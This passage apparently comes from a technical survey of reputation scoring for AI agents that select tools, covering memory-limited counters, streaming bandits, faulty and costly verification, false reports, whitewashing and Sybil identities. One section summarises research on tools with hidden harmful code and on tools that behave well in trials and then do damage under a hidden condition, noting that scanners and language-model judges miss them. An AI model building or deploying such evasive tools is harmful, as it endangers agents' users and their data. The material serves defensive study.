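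For these two rates, γ = (0.9 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.1) = 2.25. The lowest possible error is 31 per cent with 3 states, 16 per cent with 5 and 4 per cent with 9. With 16 states, which fit in 4 bits, it is 0.2 per cent.

Randomised machines can come as close to this limit as desired. In Hellman and Cover's design, the states form a row, and each success moves the record one step up and each failure one step down. The exceptions are at the ends, where a failure moves the record out of the top state, or a success out of the bottom state, only with a small probability that the designer sets. The record therefore spends nearly all its time at one end or the other, where the answer is most reliable.

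This design is too slow to be practical here. Both tools succeed far more often than they fail, by 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, so both would drift to the top state unless the bottom state were much harder to leave. To balance the two errors, the probability of leaving the bottom must be 6^(S − 1) times smaller than the probability of leaving the top, where S is the number of states and 6 is the geometric mean of 9 and 4. With nine states, the factor is about 1.7 million. A good tool that reaches the bottom state through bad luck would stay there, on average, for at least 1.7 million successes. An agent with full counters reaches the same 4 per cent error after about 150 outcomes.

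A deterministic rule can be much faster. Berg and colleagues (2020) analyse a test that stores only the length of the current run of successes or failures and stops when a run is long enough. For example, a tool could pass if it succeeds 25 times in a row before it fails three times in a row. By their formula, a tool that succeeds 90 per cent of the time passes about 90 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time passes about 11 per cent of the time. This example needs 29 states, or 5 bits. To reach a very low error at these two success rates, this kind of test needs about five times as many states as the randomised machine, which is little more than two extra bits. Because the test stops after one decision, it is better suited to admitting a new tool than to monitoring an established one.

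Telling two known success rates apart takes much less memory than estimating an unknown one. With 16 states, the estimating machine has a typical error of 0.10 at p = 0.8, which is as large as the gap between the two tools' success rates. In general, S states can separate two rates that differ by about 1/S, but can estimate a rate only to within about 1/√S. However, the test needs the two candidate rates in advance, and these are seldom available for a registry of unfamiliar tools.

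All these limits hold only if the rule stays the same over time. If the rule can depend on how many outcomes have arrived, three states are enough to push the error towards zero. The survey excludes such rules because counting the outcomes also takes memory, and the count grows without limit.

### Remembering only a few providers

The methods so far keep a small record for every provider, while a separate line of research gives an agent exact counters for only a few providers at a time. Suppose n providers appear one after another and the agent has room for m of them. It can use only a provider that it currently stores. In *Tight Memory-Regret Lower Bounds for Streaming Bandits* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), dropping a provider to make room erases the provider's identity, average result and number of trials. A "bandit" is a problem of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs,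 named after the one-armed bandit in a casino.

If the agent only wants to find a good provider, this restriction barely increases the number of trials it needs. It needs on the order of (n/ε²) × log(1/δ) trials, however much memory it has, to find a provider whose success rate is within ε of the best, with a probability of error of at most δ. Wang (2023), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Single-pass Streaming Multi-armed Bandits*, draws on an algorithm that does this in one pass through the list while storing a single provider. Maiti, Patil and Khan (2020), in *Streaming Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, found a mistake in the analysis of an earlier method for this problem and constructed lists on which it picks a bad option more often than claimed.

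An agent that tries out providers on real jobs also loses some successes, because weaker providers fail more often. Regret is the expected number of successes lost over T jobs, compared with giving every job to the best provider. An agent that can store all n providers can keep its worst-case regret to the order of √(nT).

With two slots, the agent can use a simple method from Maiti and colleagues. The agent keeps the best provider so far, which they call the king, and tries each newcomer on a fixed number of jobs. If the newcomer has a higher share of successes than the king, it becomes king. After trying every provider, the agent gives the king all the remaining jobs.

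The number of trials per provider, r, involves a trade-off. Testing costs up to n × r lost successes. The estimates are accurate only to about 1/√r, so the final king may be worse than the best provider by that much on each of the T jobs, which costs T/√r. The two costs are equal when r = (T/n)^(2/3), and the regret is then of the order of n^(1/3) × T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. With 100 providers and a million jobs, that means 464 trials each and a regret of about 46,000, compared with 10,000 for an agent that stores them all. (These figures ignore constant factors.)

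Wang proves that an agent making a single pass can't improve on this rate even if it can store a twentieth of the list. The proof uses a list on which the agent can go wrong by testing too much or too little. In the first half, every provider succeeds half the time, except one that is slightly better. The last provider on the list is equally likely to be ordinary, succeeding half the time, or excellent, succeeding 75 per cent of the time. If the agent tests the first half thoroughly and the last provider turns out to be excellent, it has wasted many jobs on mediocre providers. If it hurries, it will often drop the slightly better provider, and if the last one turns out to be ordinary, it has to use a slightly worse provider for every remaining job. The same rate holds when the providers arrive in random order.

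The rate alone doesn't determine a method's regret, though. In Wang's simulations, methods that find a near-best provider and then stick with it had at most 70 per cent of the average regret of the method that tests every provider equally.

*Understanding Memory-Regret Trade-Off for Streaming Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (He, Ye and Zhang, 2024) extends the limit to larger memories. In one pass, the regret still grows as T^(2/3) when the agent can store all providers but one. The paper's formula gives (T/n)^(2/3) in that case, and its theorem applies only when T is sufficiently large. With 100 providers, this stays below the ordinary √(nT) until about 100 trillion jobs, so the missing slot matters less than the usual regret from learning until then.

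Going through the list again helps much more than adding a few memory slots. *A Sharp Memory-Regret Trade-Off for Multi-Pass Streaming Bandits* (Agarwal, Khanna and Patil, 2022) shows that with B passes the power of T falls to 2^B/(2^(B+1) − 1), even if the agent stores only a handful of providers. The first pass gives a rough estimate of the best provider's quality, so the agent can reject weak providers after fewer trials in later passes. The table applies He and colleagues' formula for small memories to 100 providers and a million jobs, again without constant or logarithmic factors.

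| Passes through the list | Power of T | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 46,000 |
| 2 | 4/7 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 8/15 | 14,000 |
| 4 | 16/31 | 12,000 |
| All providers stored | 1/2 | 10,000 |

Li and colleagues derive a somewhat higher limit, which would roughly double the figure for four passes. With either limit, an agent that can reread its list recovers most of the loss within a few passes. Agents that choose tools from a registry can usually do this, since the listings remain available and a second look takes one query. The one-pass limit applies more naturally to offers that expire, such as bids from subagents for a particular job. This limit also assumes that the agent learns only from its own trials. If the agent can look up shared counters, dropping a provider from its own memory doesn't erase the provider's record.

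### What a pair of counts leaves out

Even exact counters of unlimited size discard most of a provider's history. A record of 90 successes and 10 failures fits more than 17 trillion different sequences of outcomes. Under the assumptions of the beta-binomial score, the sequence adds nothing to the estimate of p, but in practice the agent may need some of what the counts leave out:

- the order and dates of the outcomes, which could reveal that a tool has recently broken
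- the type of task, which could reveal that a tool fails on one kind of input
- who reported each outcome, and how many different raters there were
- how the verifier checked the outcome
- how much damage each failure did

Suppose two tools, E and F, have each converted the same 90 one-page receipts and ten 50-page contracts. E failed on nine receipts and one contract. F converted every receipt correctly and failed on all ten contracts. Both have 90 successes and 10 failures, so both score 0.892 under the flat prior. But E's failures spoiled 59 pages and F's spoiled 500. An agent with another contract to convert should choose E, while an agent with a receipt should choose F. Any score computed only from the two totals is the same for both tools, so neither agent can use it to choose between them, however many bits the counters have.

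Some of the missing information would take only a few more bits. Recording the length of the current run of failures, up to 15, takes 4 bits and would expose a tool that has just stopped working. Separate counters for receipts and contracts would expose F, although each pair would then rest on fewer outcomes. Information about the raters takes more memory. According to the survey by Berg and colleagues, estimating the number of different items in an arbitrary stream to within a fraction ε takes about 1/ε² bits, plus the logarithm of the stream's length. To know the number of different raters to within 10 per cent, a registry would therefore need on the order of 100 bits per provider, compared with 13 for the counts themselves, and it would still count fifty accounts belonging to one publisher as fifty raters.

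## Mathematics of costly and faulty verification

The limits in the previous section assumed that every outcome is known. In practice, somebody has to pay a verifier to find out whether a job succeeded, and the verifier makes mistakes.

Suppose that tool G succeeds on 90 per cent of its jobs and tool H on 80 per cent, and an agent checks n jobs from each with a verifier that is never wrong. The gap between the two observed success shares averages 0.1. Its standard deviation is √((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)/n), or 0.5/√n. G comes out ahead with 95 per cent probability when the average gap is 1.645 standard deviations wide. For two success rates p and q, the number of checks per tool is therefore

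n = 1.645² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)²

For G and H this gives about 68 checks per tool, or 136 in total. If a person charges $2 to compare a converted invoice with its scan, the checks cost $272. An agent that picked one of the two tools at random would average 15 failures per 100 jobs, compared with 10.5 after the checks. If a failure costs $20, the checks pay for themselves after about 300 jobs.

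Tools with similar success rates are expensive to tell apart because the formula for the number of checks divides by the square of the gap between the rates. Distinguishing a 90 per cent success rate from 85 per cent takes 236 checks per tool, or $944 in all. Distinguishing 90 per cent from 89 per cent takes about 5,100 checks per tool and costs more than $20,000, and choosing the better tool then prevents one failure in every 100 jobs.

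The agent can save money by checking one job from each tool per round and stopping as soon as one tool is four successes ahead, instead of fixing n in advance. The lead changes only when one tool succeeds and the other fails. G gains on H in 18 per cent of rounds, and H gains on G in 8 per cent. H reaches a lead of four first with probability 1/(1 + (0.18/0.08)⁴), or 3.8 per cent. On average the agent stops after 37 checks per tool, about half the fixed number. If both tools succeeded 85 per cent of the time, they would be equally good choices and the agent would stop after about 63 checks per tool on average.

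### Verifiers that make mistakes

Let a be the probability that the verifier passes good work, and b the probability that it passes bad work. A tool with success rate p then passes a check with probability

b + (a − b) × p

Faulty checks shrink the observed gap between two tools to a − b times its true size. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, G passes 84 per cent of its checks and H passes 78 per cent, so a gap of 10 points becomes 6. The agent then needs about 230 checks per tool instead of 68.

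Faulty checks can still save money. If a language model makes these errors but costs 5 cents per check, the 460 checks cost $23 instead of $272. The pass rates understate the tools' success rates, but an agent can rank the tools without correcting them. To estimate the success rates, it can subtract b from each pass rate and divide by a − b if it knows a and b, which turns 0.84 back into 0.90.

All this holds only if the verifier makes the same errors for both tools. Suppose H's publisher learns what the verifier looks for and makes bad output look right, so that b rises to 0.8 for H alone. H now passes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 88 per cent of its checks, while G still passes 84 per cent. More checks then make the wrong ranking more likely. The probability that H leads is about 75 per cent after 68 checks per tool, 89 per cent after 230 and 99.5 per cent after 1,000.

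| Verifier | Passes good work | Passes bad work | G's pass rate | H's pass rate | Checks per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 68 |
| Faulty | 90% | 30% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 230 |
| Lenient | 90% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1,530 |
| Fooled by H | 90% | 30% for G, 80% for H | 0.84 | 0.88 | no number is enough |

With b at 0.8, any tool that succeeds on more than 40 per cent of its jobs would overtake G. This can happen even if the publisher is honest. The introduction's test, which adds up invoice items, never detects a misread supplier name, so b is 1 for a tool whose only mistakes are in names.

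The agent can catch this by paying for a few expensive human checks on work that the cheap verifier has passed. About 96 per cent of G's passed jobs are actually good, compared with 82 per cent of H's, and about two dozen checks per tool would usually reveal the difference. Multiplying each tool's pass rate by the share of its passed jobs that are good gives 0.81 for G and 0.72 for H. This restores the right order, provided that the verifier rejects the same share of good work from both tools.

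### Missing and selective checks

An agent never checks most uses of a tool, so the system has to decide how to count them. If the system counts unchecked uses as successes and the agent checks 10 per cent of uses, G's score rises to 0.99 and H's to 0.98. Even a tool that failed half the time would score 0.95.

This default is equivalent to a verifier that passes all good work and 90 per cent of bad work. Separating G from H takes about 800 uses of each, but only 80 of those include a check, slightly more than the original 68. The compressed scores do little harm to the ranking as long as the agent checks both tools equally often. If it checks 20 per cent of G's jobs but only 5 per cent of H's, G scores 0.98 and H scores 0.99, so the worse tool ranks higher. The framework from Tomašev and colleagues lets delegators verify trusted agents less, which under this default would raise those agents'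 scores further. Leaving unchecked uses out of both counters fixes the problem.

Counting only checked jobs can bias a tool's score if the agent checks some kinds of job more than others. Suppose a tool converts 90 receipts, failing on 5 per cent, and 10 contracts, failing on 40 per cent. Its overall success rate is 91.5 per cent, but an agent that checks every contract and only one receipt in ten would see a success rate of about 77 per cent. The agent can correct this by dividing each checked outcome by the probability of checking it, so that a checked receipt counts as ten receipts and a checked contract as one. The average is then 91.5 per cent again, but the counters add up to 100 outcomes from only 19 checks, so a lower bound computed from them would be far too high.

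*Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) uses this kind of weighting. Its results require that the decision to check a job doesn't depend on how the job turned out. Complaints break this condition, because people are more likely to examine a job that already looks wrong.

Scores are also biased because an agent only gets evidence about the tools it uses. Suppose it tries each new tool three times and drops any that fails once. It would drop a tool with a 90 per cent success rate 27 per cent of the time. Those dropped tools would have an average recorded success rate of 63 per cent, and nobody would collect the evidence to correct it. A tool that was lucky in its three trials stays in use, so its score soon falls to its true level. Unfairly low scores therefore last longer than unfairly high ones. No weighting can correct this, because the probability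 of checking a dropped tool is zero. The agent has to keep giving dropped tools an occasional job.

### Spending a checking budget

An agent with several candidates can check them all equally or concentrate on those closest to the best. For four tools that succeed 90, 85, 80 and 60 per cent of the time, separating the top two with equal checking takes 236 checks per tool, or $1,888 in all. If the agent drops each tool once it is clearly behind, the weakest needs about 10 checks and the next weakest 68, and the total falls to $1,100. The agent doesn't know the gaps beforehand, though, and it needs extra margin because every comparison is another chance to drop the best tool by mistake.

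*Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) covers an agent that learns from its own choices and also receives occasional free observations. The number of observations needed to rule out a weaker option grows with 1/gap², but it is best to divide the free ones in proportion to 1/gap. For the three weaker tools above, with gaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, the shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The tool with the smallest gap gets 60 per cent, rather than the 78 per cent it would get in proportion to 1/gap², because the agent loses few successes by using it on real jobs.

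When every observation has a price, the agent's regret also includes what it spends on checks. Let c be the price of a check divided by the value of a success, which is $2/$20 = 0.1 here. Separating two tools with a gap of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² checks, at a cost of c/Δ². Failing to separate them costs up to Δ × T over T jobs. The agent is worst off when these costs are equal, at Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), and its regret is then of the order of

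c^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

With free observations, the worst-case regret grows only as √T. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) explain the difference in *Active Reinforcement Learning*. Trying a tool that is almost as good as the best loses almost no reward when observations are free, but a paid check costs the same however close the two tools are.

Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, introduced a version in which the agent may pay to see the result of any option, including ones it didn't use. They proved that their worst-case bounds, which also grow as T^(2/3), can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors. To see the result of an unused tool, the agent would have to run that tool on the same job, so c would have to include the cost of that run. According to Baudry and colleagues' review, Tucker and colleagues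 proved in 2023 that regret is at least of the order of c^(1/3) × T^(2/3) when the agent can pay only to check the tool it used.

With k tools, the rate becomes (c × k)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For 100 tools, a million jobs and c = 0.1, the regret is about 21,500 lost successes, compared with 10,000 if checks were free (again ignoring constant factors). The agent would check about a fifth of its jobs. Regret grows slowly with the cost of a check, doubling only when that cost rises eightfold.

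These are worst cases, in which success rates may change in any way over time. If they stay fixed and the best tool leads by at least Δ, the cost of information is only of the order of

(c × k/Δ²) × log T

With a lead of 0.1, this is about 13,800 for a million jobs, and another million would add only about 700. An agent can't tell in advance which situation it is in. Baudry and colleagues designed two algorithms that handle both, for jobs with known features such as document type. Both achieve the T^(2/3) rate in the worst case and check less and less often when the tools turn out to be stable. One has better growth in T, but its bound for stable tools can become very large if some kind of job is rare. The other avoids this but has extra logarithmic factors. Neither guarantee covers a verifier that one provider has learned to fool, because the proofs assume that observations are correct on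 average. The analysis, like that in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024), also assumes for simplicity that every check costs the same.

If the success rates never change, the best plan is to check for a while and then stop for good. As Krueger and colleagues point out, an agent that skips a check has the same information at the next job and fewer jobs left, so a check that wasn't worth making before is worth even less now. Deciding when to stop is harder, because a single further check rarely changes which tool looks best, so an agent that considers only the next check will stop too early.

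Their rule of thumb instead estimates how many checks in a row it would take for the runner-up to catch up with the leader:

2 × ((m + 1) × gap)²

Here m is the number of checks so far. For a runner-up that trails by 0.1 after 39 checks, the formula gives 32 checks, which would cost $64. The agent keeps checking if this cost is less than the loss it expects from committing to the leader now, multiplied by a constant that the designer sets. Suppose the constant is 1 and the expected loss is 1 per cent of the remaining successes. The agent should then keep checking with 1,000 jobs left, when the expected loss is $200, but stop with 200 left, when it is $40. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the rule never quite beat the best competing method, but its performance held up better across different prices.

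### Deterring cheats and careless raters

A provider that knows the checks have stopped can safely lower its quality. Random spot checks that never stop can deter this. Suppose a provider can save an amount g per job by running a cheaper model, which lowers its success rate by d. The agent checks a share r of the jobs, and each failed check costs the provider L in lost business. The cheaper model raises the chance of failing a check by (a − b) × d, so switching to it doesn't pay as long as

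r × (a − b) × d × L > g

Suppose g is $0.50 and L is $20. If the provider stops doing the work altogether and its success rate falls from 0.9 to 0, perfect checks on 2.8 per cent of jobs are enough to deter it. With the faulty verifier (a = 0.9, b = 0.3), the share is 4.6 per cent. Small reductions in quality are much harder to deter. Deterring a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 requires checking 25 per cent of jobs with a perfect verifier and 42 per cent with the faulty one. If the provider can fool the verifier as H did (b = 0.8), deterring it from stopping work altogether requires checking 28 per cent of jobs. No amount of checking then deters the fall from 0.9 to 0.8, because even checking every job would cost the provider an average of only $0.20 per job in lost business, while it saves $0.50.

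If the penalty for a failed check is large, the operator can check rarely, but a score based on two counters, successes and failures, may not penalize failure enough. Provider B has 90 successes and 15 failures, and one more failure lowers its score only from 0.850 to 0.843, so it may lose few customers. The operator could give failed checks more weight, but the verifier's mistakes would then hurt honest providers more. The penalty also can't exceed what the provider would lose by abandoning its identity and starting again.

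Raters need a reason to check carefully, too. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study raters who can either make an effort to judge quality or report something they notice without effort. A rater of file converters could compare the output with the scan or just report whether the file opens. Peer prediction motivates raters by paying them according to how well their reports agree with those of other raters, so it needs no trusted verifier. But raters can also agree by all reporting whether the file opens. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can rule this out if it uses only raters' reports and is designed without knowing how their observations are distributed. When judging quality takes effort, there are always situations in which every rater earns more by reporting the effortless signal than by judging honestly.

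Gao and colleagues propose paying a fixed amount for most reports and comparing a random share r with a trusted evaluation. Effort is then worthwhile for a rater, whatever the others do, if r times the extra reward it can expect from a careful report when checked is at least the cost of the effort. If careful reports match the trusted evaluation 90 per cent of the time and careless ones 60 per cent, a $5 bonus for a match gives a careful rater an average of $1.50 more per comparison. If the effort costs $0.30, the system has to compare at least 20 per cent of reports. Paying raters to agree with each other on the remaining reports doesn't reduce this share in their model, because the checks then have to draw a whole group of raters away from the low-effort signal, rather than one rater at a time. Gao and colleagues report that a grading system of the simpler kind, without payments for agreement,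 worked well over three years of a large university class.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute that peer prediction generally makes things worse. They point out that the earlier result fixes the rewards in advance, adds them up task by task and assumes that careless raters all see exactly the same low-effort signal. They measure an agreement scheme by the share of tasks that a spot-checking scheme would have to check to motivate raters equally well. In their simulation, 50 raters labelled 500 tasks and were paid by rank. Simple agreement payments were better at keeping raters at 60 per cent of full effort than checking 60 per cent of the tasks. Agreement schemes worked less well when effort was low, because each rater's peers then gave noisy answers.

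The disagreement arises largely from different assumptions about whether raters share a signal that takes little effort to observe. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, raters who make no effort answer at random, independently of one another, so they have nothing to coordinate on. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks do offer such a signal, such as how authoritative a language model's answer sounds. Agents that rate tools may be especially prone to this problem because many run on the same few models and could make the same mistakes without colluding. Agreement among such raters is weak evidence that a tool worked, so at least some checks should come from a trusted verifier.

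### Successful jobs with hidden harm

A verifier can correctly judge that a tool did its job and still miss other things the tool did. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, added hidden harmful code to 5,727 real tools from public catalogues, such as code that leaks or deletes an agent's data. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and every one did both its advertised job and the hidden harm. A verifier that checks only the result of the job would pass all 130, and their success counters would rise with every use.

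Checking a tool's code is a different kind of verification, with its own error rates. Hu and colleagues combined six scanners and counted a tool as harmful if any of them flagged it. The combination missed between 0.5 and 21.5 per cent of the altered tools, depending on the kind of harm, but flagged 51 to 82 per cent of ordinary code repositories across categories. Averaged over all categories, the probability of passing was about 0.34 for harmless code and 0.08 for harmful code. If one tool in 100 hid something harmful, the scanners would flag about nine of the ten harmful tools in a set of 1,000, along with about 650 of the 990 harmless ones.

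Even the low miss rate may understate how much harmful code the scanners miss. When the harmful code stood alone, they missed up to 85 per cent of it for some kinds of harm. Hu and colleagues suggest that the scanners missed less when ordinary code surrounded the harmful code partly because they raised false alarms about the ordinary code. Repeated scans won't average out these errors as repeated checks on different jobs do, because a scanner will mostly give the same result for the same code.

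*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TRUST-BENCH, a set of 1,970 test episodes in which an agent tries a tool three times and then decides whether to let it carry out a final action. The harmful tools behave plausibly in the trials and do damage only if the final action meets a hidden condition. If all three trials count as successes, harmful and safe tools both score 0.8 under the flat prior.

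Language models without special training were poor verifiers here. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, passed 20 per cent of the harmless actions and 22 per cent of the harmful ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information. Another language-model judge and two existing safeguards passed everything. Yan and colleagues did much better with models trained on the benchmark's own episodes. These models received a summary of warnings and inconsistencies from the trials, along with the details of the final action. The best of them passed 95 per cent of harmless actions and 4 per cent of harmful ones. On episodes from two other benchmarks, the method passed about 75 per cent of harmless actions and 2 per cent of harmful ones. These results come from constructed cases with exactly three trials, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence.

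Random spot checks are a poor way to find rare harm. If a tool does damage on one job in 1,000, an agent needs about 3,000 random checks, costing $6,000, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. The agent would do better to check the actions that could do the most damage, such as exporting a customer list, before they run, regardless of the tool's score.

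## Mathematics of manipulated counts

A provider that can't fool the verifier can still attack the counters by filing false reports or choosing when to fail. Simple arithmetic shows how much each attack requires.

### The price of false reports

Let m be a provider's share of successes over n reports, and suppose someone wants to move it to t. With x false successes the share becomes (mn + x)/(n + x). Setting this equal to t and solving for x gives the price of false praise:

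x = n(t − m)/(1 − t)

With y false failures the share becomes mn/(n + y), so the price of false blame is

y = n(m − t)/t

For a provider with 100 reports, raising the score from 0.7 to 0.9 takes 200 false reports of success, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 takes only 29 false reports of failure. Under the flat prior, the same formulas hold for the posterior mean with n + 2 in place of n.

False failures move a high score more than false successes do, because the score has more room to fall than to rise. If m is the share of successes in n reports, one false success raises the share by (1 − m)/(n + 1), and one false failure lowers it by m/(n + 1). At m = 0.9, the false failure moves the share nine times as far. The two effects are equal at m = 0.5, and below that the false success moves the share further.

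An attacker may still prefer to praise itself falsely rather than blame its rivals. A provider at 0.8 with 100 reports can catch up with a rival at 0.9 that has as many reports by inventing 100 successes for itself or 13 failures for the rival. If eight such rivals are ahead, it needs 104 false failures to catch them all, but still only 100 false successes. Requiring proof of payment for each report can also make praise cheaper than blame. Suppose jobs cost $1 and the platform keeps 2 per cent. A provider that buys from itself loses only the fee, so 200 false successes cost $4. The 29 false failures cost $29, because the attacker has to pay the rival for each job. Actual prices differ widely between registries and have to be measured.

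Both formulas are proportional to n, so new providers' scores are the easiest to manipulate. With ten reports instead of 100, the same shifts take 20 false successes or three false failures. A provider with no record reaches a posterior mean of 0.9 after eight false successes.

Forgetting also makes the scores of established providers easy to move. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, which caps the effective sample size at 50, a burst of 55 false successes raises the success share from 0.7 to 0.9, and 13 false failures lower it back to 0.7, however long the record is. The effect fades as honest reports arrive, so the attacker has to keep adding false ones. Holding a provider at 0.9 when its honest share is 0.7 takes two false successes for every honest report, and holding one at 0.7 when its honest share is 0.9 takes two false failures for every seven honest reports.

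A registry could rule out false blame by counting only successes. But Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, point out that honest raters then have no way to report a provider that praises itself. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, allows negative votes on answers but deducts one point of reputation from the voter for each, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*.

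### Failing without losing a good score

On-off behaviour requires no false reports. Suppose agents use only providers with a posterior mean of at least 0.9, and a provider has 100 real successes and no failures. Without forgetting, it can fail ten times in a row and still score 101/112, or 0.902. The eleventh failure takes it below the cut-off. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, the fourth failure does so, because the 100 successes count as only 43. If agents applied the cut-off to the 95 per cent lower bound instead, without forgetting, the provider could fail at most five times and remain eligible.

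Forgetting limits the damage but also shortens the punishment. If the provider fails 100 times in a row, returning to a score of 0.9 takes 808 successes without forgetting, but only 116 with a forgetting factor of 0.98. The provider can earn these successes from less demanding agents or fabricate them.

A patient provider can avoid punishment by spacing out its failures. Over a long record without forgetting, the posterior mean approaches the plain share of successes, so a provider can fail at a rate close to 1 minus the cut-off, or almost 10 per cent for a cut-off of 0.9. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, a provider that fails exactly every 14th job, or 7 per cent of the time, never drops below 0.9. An honest provider with the same failure rate would score below the cut-off about 30 per cent of the time, because its failures come at random and sometimes cluster. A counter for runs of failures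 wouldn't expose the cheat, since its failures are never consecutive.

The provider can also choose which jobs to fail. Suppose one job in 20 is worth $100 and the others are worth $1 each. A provider that does every small job well and fails every large one has a success share of 0.95. It passes the cut-off with or without forgetting, even though the jobs it failed make up 84 per cent of the total value.

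Weighting reports by job value, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, would reveal this without extra memory, because the provider's share of successes would fall to 19/119, or 0.16. But one false report of a $1,000 job would then outweigh 900 genuine reports of $1 jobs, so value weights are safest where the fee for a fake sale rises with its price.

### Starting again under a new name

A low score hurts a provider only while the provider keeps its name. Once the score falls below a newcomer's, the provider benefits from whitewashing, or returning under a new name, if new names are free. With the flat prior, a provider with 100 successes falls below a newcomer's score after 101 failures in a row. If newcomers start at a community average of 0.85, with a prior weight of 2, this happens after only 18 failures.

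The prior also determines how much work a restart costs. With prior weight K and starting score g, a newcomer reaches a cut-off of t after

K(t − g)/(1 − t)

successes. This is the formula for false praise with the prior in place of the record. For a cut-off of 0.8, the flat prior requires three successes, and a prior with g = 0.2 and K = 5 requires 15. With g = 0.85 a newcomer qualifies at once, so a cheat could fail its first job, change its name and repeat this forever.

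In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed why honest newcomers can't escape such a penalty. In their model, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1, while two defectors earn nothing. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, which keeps cooperation almost complete even when players occasionally make mistakes. If players can change names at will, they can defect and return as newcomers.

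Having everybody stop cooperating as soon as anyone defects could deter defection, but in a large population cooperation would collapse because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. A sturdier convention imposes dues on newcomers, who cooperate even though established players sometimes defect against them.

Dues deter cheating if the expected loss from returning as a newcomer is at least as large as the immediate gain from defecting against a cooperator, which is 1. If established players collect dues in a share q of their meetings with newcomers, a cheat who returns as a newcomer loses an average of (2 − α) × q, and stays long enough to incur this loss with probability 1 − α. For α = 0.1, 0.9 × 1.9 × q must be at least 1, so q must be at least 58.5 per cent. At that minimum, the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 instead of 1.

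Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where mistakes are rare but do happen, no equilibrium can do noticeably better than one in which newcomers transfer value to established players. Established players must do sufficiently better than newcomers, or they would cheat and start over, and this transfer is the least wasteful way to create that gap. A slow start with low stakes is less efficient in the model because nobody gains what the newcomer gives up. For tools, this favors discounts from newcomers over a long probation on trivial jobs. However, probation also gives agents evidence about quality, which the model leaves out.

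The dues are an incentive, whereas a prior is meant to be a guess about quality, but both justify a low starting score when new names are easy to get. Suppose that each month a registry gains 100 new tools that succeed 90 per cent of the time and 100 new names for old cheats that succeed 20 per cent of the time. Newcomers then succeed 55 per cent of the time on average, however good the established tools are. The registry should therefore estimate g from the early records of past newcomers rather than from the records of the whole community.

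Feldman and Chuang reached a similar conclusion in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, using an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread. Players who judge others by reputation can defeat whitewashers only if they seldom cooperate with strangers, which lowers everyone's welfare.

Charging for names removes the need to distrust newcomers, but the right fee differs between participants. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, α is 0.1 and wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. The fee must be about 111 to deter wealthy players from cheating, but a poor player can expect to earn only about 10 over a lifetime, so they would stay out.

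Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that are free but irreplaceable. An intermediary certifies one pseudonym per person for each community, using a cryptographic method that prevents it from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. In their model, this restores full cooperation. A software registry would also have to decide who counts as one person, because a publisher can set up several companies.

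### Why symmetric scores can't stop Sybil identities

A publisher with many names can use them to file reports as well as to escape its record. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) represent ratings as a network, where an arrow from one account to another carries the trust that the first reports in the second. A reputation function uses this network to give each account a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, not on the accounts' names. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof unless it ranks everyone equally. With any other symmetric function, there are networks on which an account can improve its rank by creating more accounts.

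The proof uses a copy of the network. Suppose the best tool in a registry has praise from 20 accounts, which in turn have praise from others. An attacker creates a fake account for every real one and reproduces every arrow between them. The copy of the best tool now occupies the same position as the original, so a symmetric function must give both the same score, which puts the attacker at the top without having done any jobs. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, includes a stronger theorem that no symmetric function is safe even if the attacker may add only one account.

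Two public counters are symmetric when every account's report counts equally. The choice of prior, forgetting factor or ranking rule doesn't change this, because all three use the same two totals.

The copy fails if scores start from an account that the attacker can't duplicate, such as the agent's own. Maximum flow, for example, treats each arrow as a pipe whose capacity is the reported trust and measures how much can flow from the starting account to a provider. Suppose honest accounts have given an attacker a total trust of 3, and the attacker opens 1,000 accounts that all praise its tool. A simple count rises by 1,000, but the flow to the tool can't exceed 3, because everything that reaches the fake accounts has to pass through the pipes from the honest accounts to the attacker.

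Maximum flow is "value-sybilproof", meaning that fake accounts can't raise the attacker's score. The attacker's rank may still improve, because some of a rival's flow may pass through the attacker, who can cut it off. PathRank, which scores an account by its shortest path from the start, also prevents attackers from improving their rank. An attacker can lengthen a rival's shortest path only if it runs through the attacker, in which case the attacker is closer to the start and already ranks higher.

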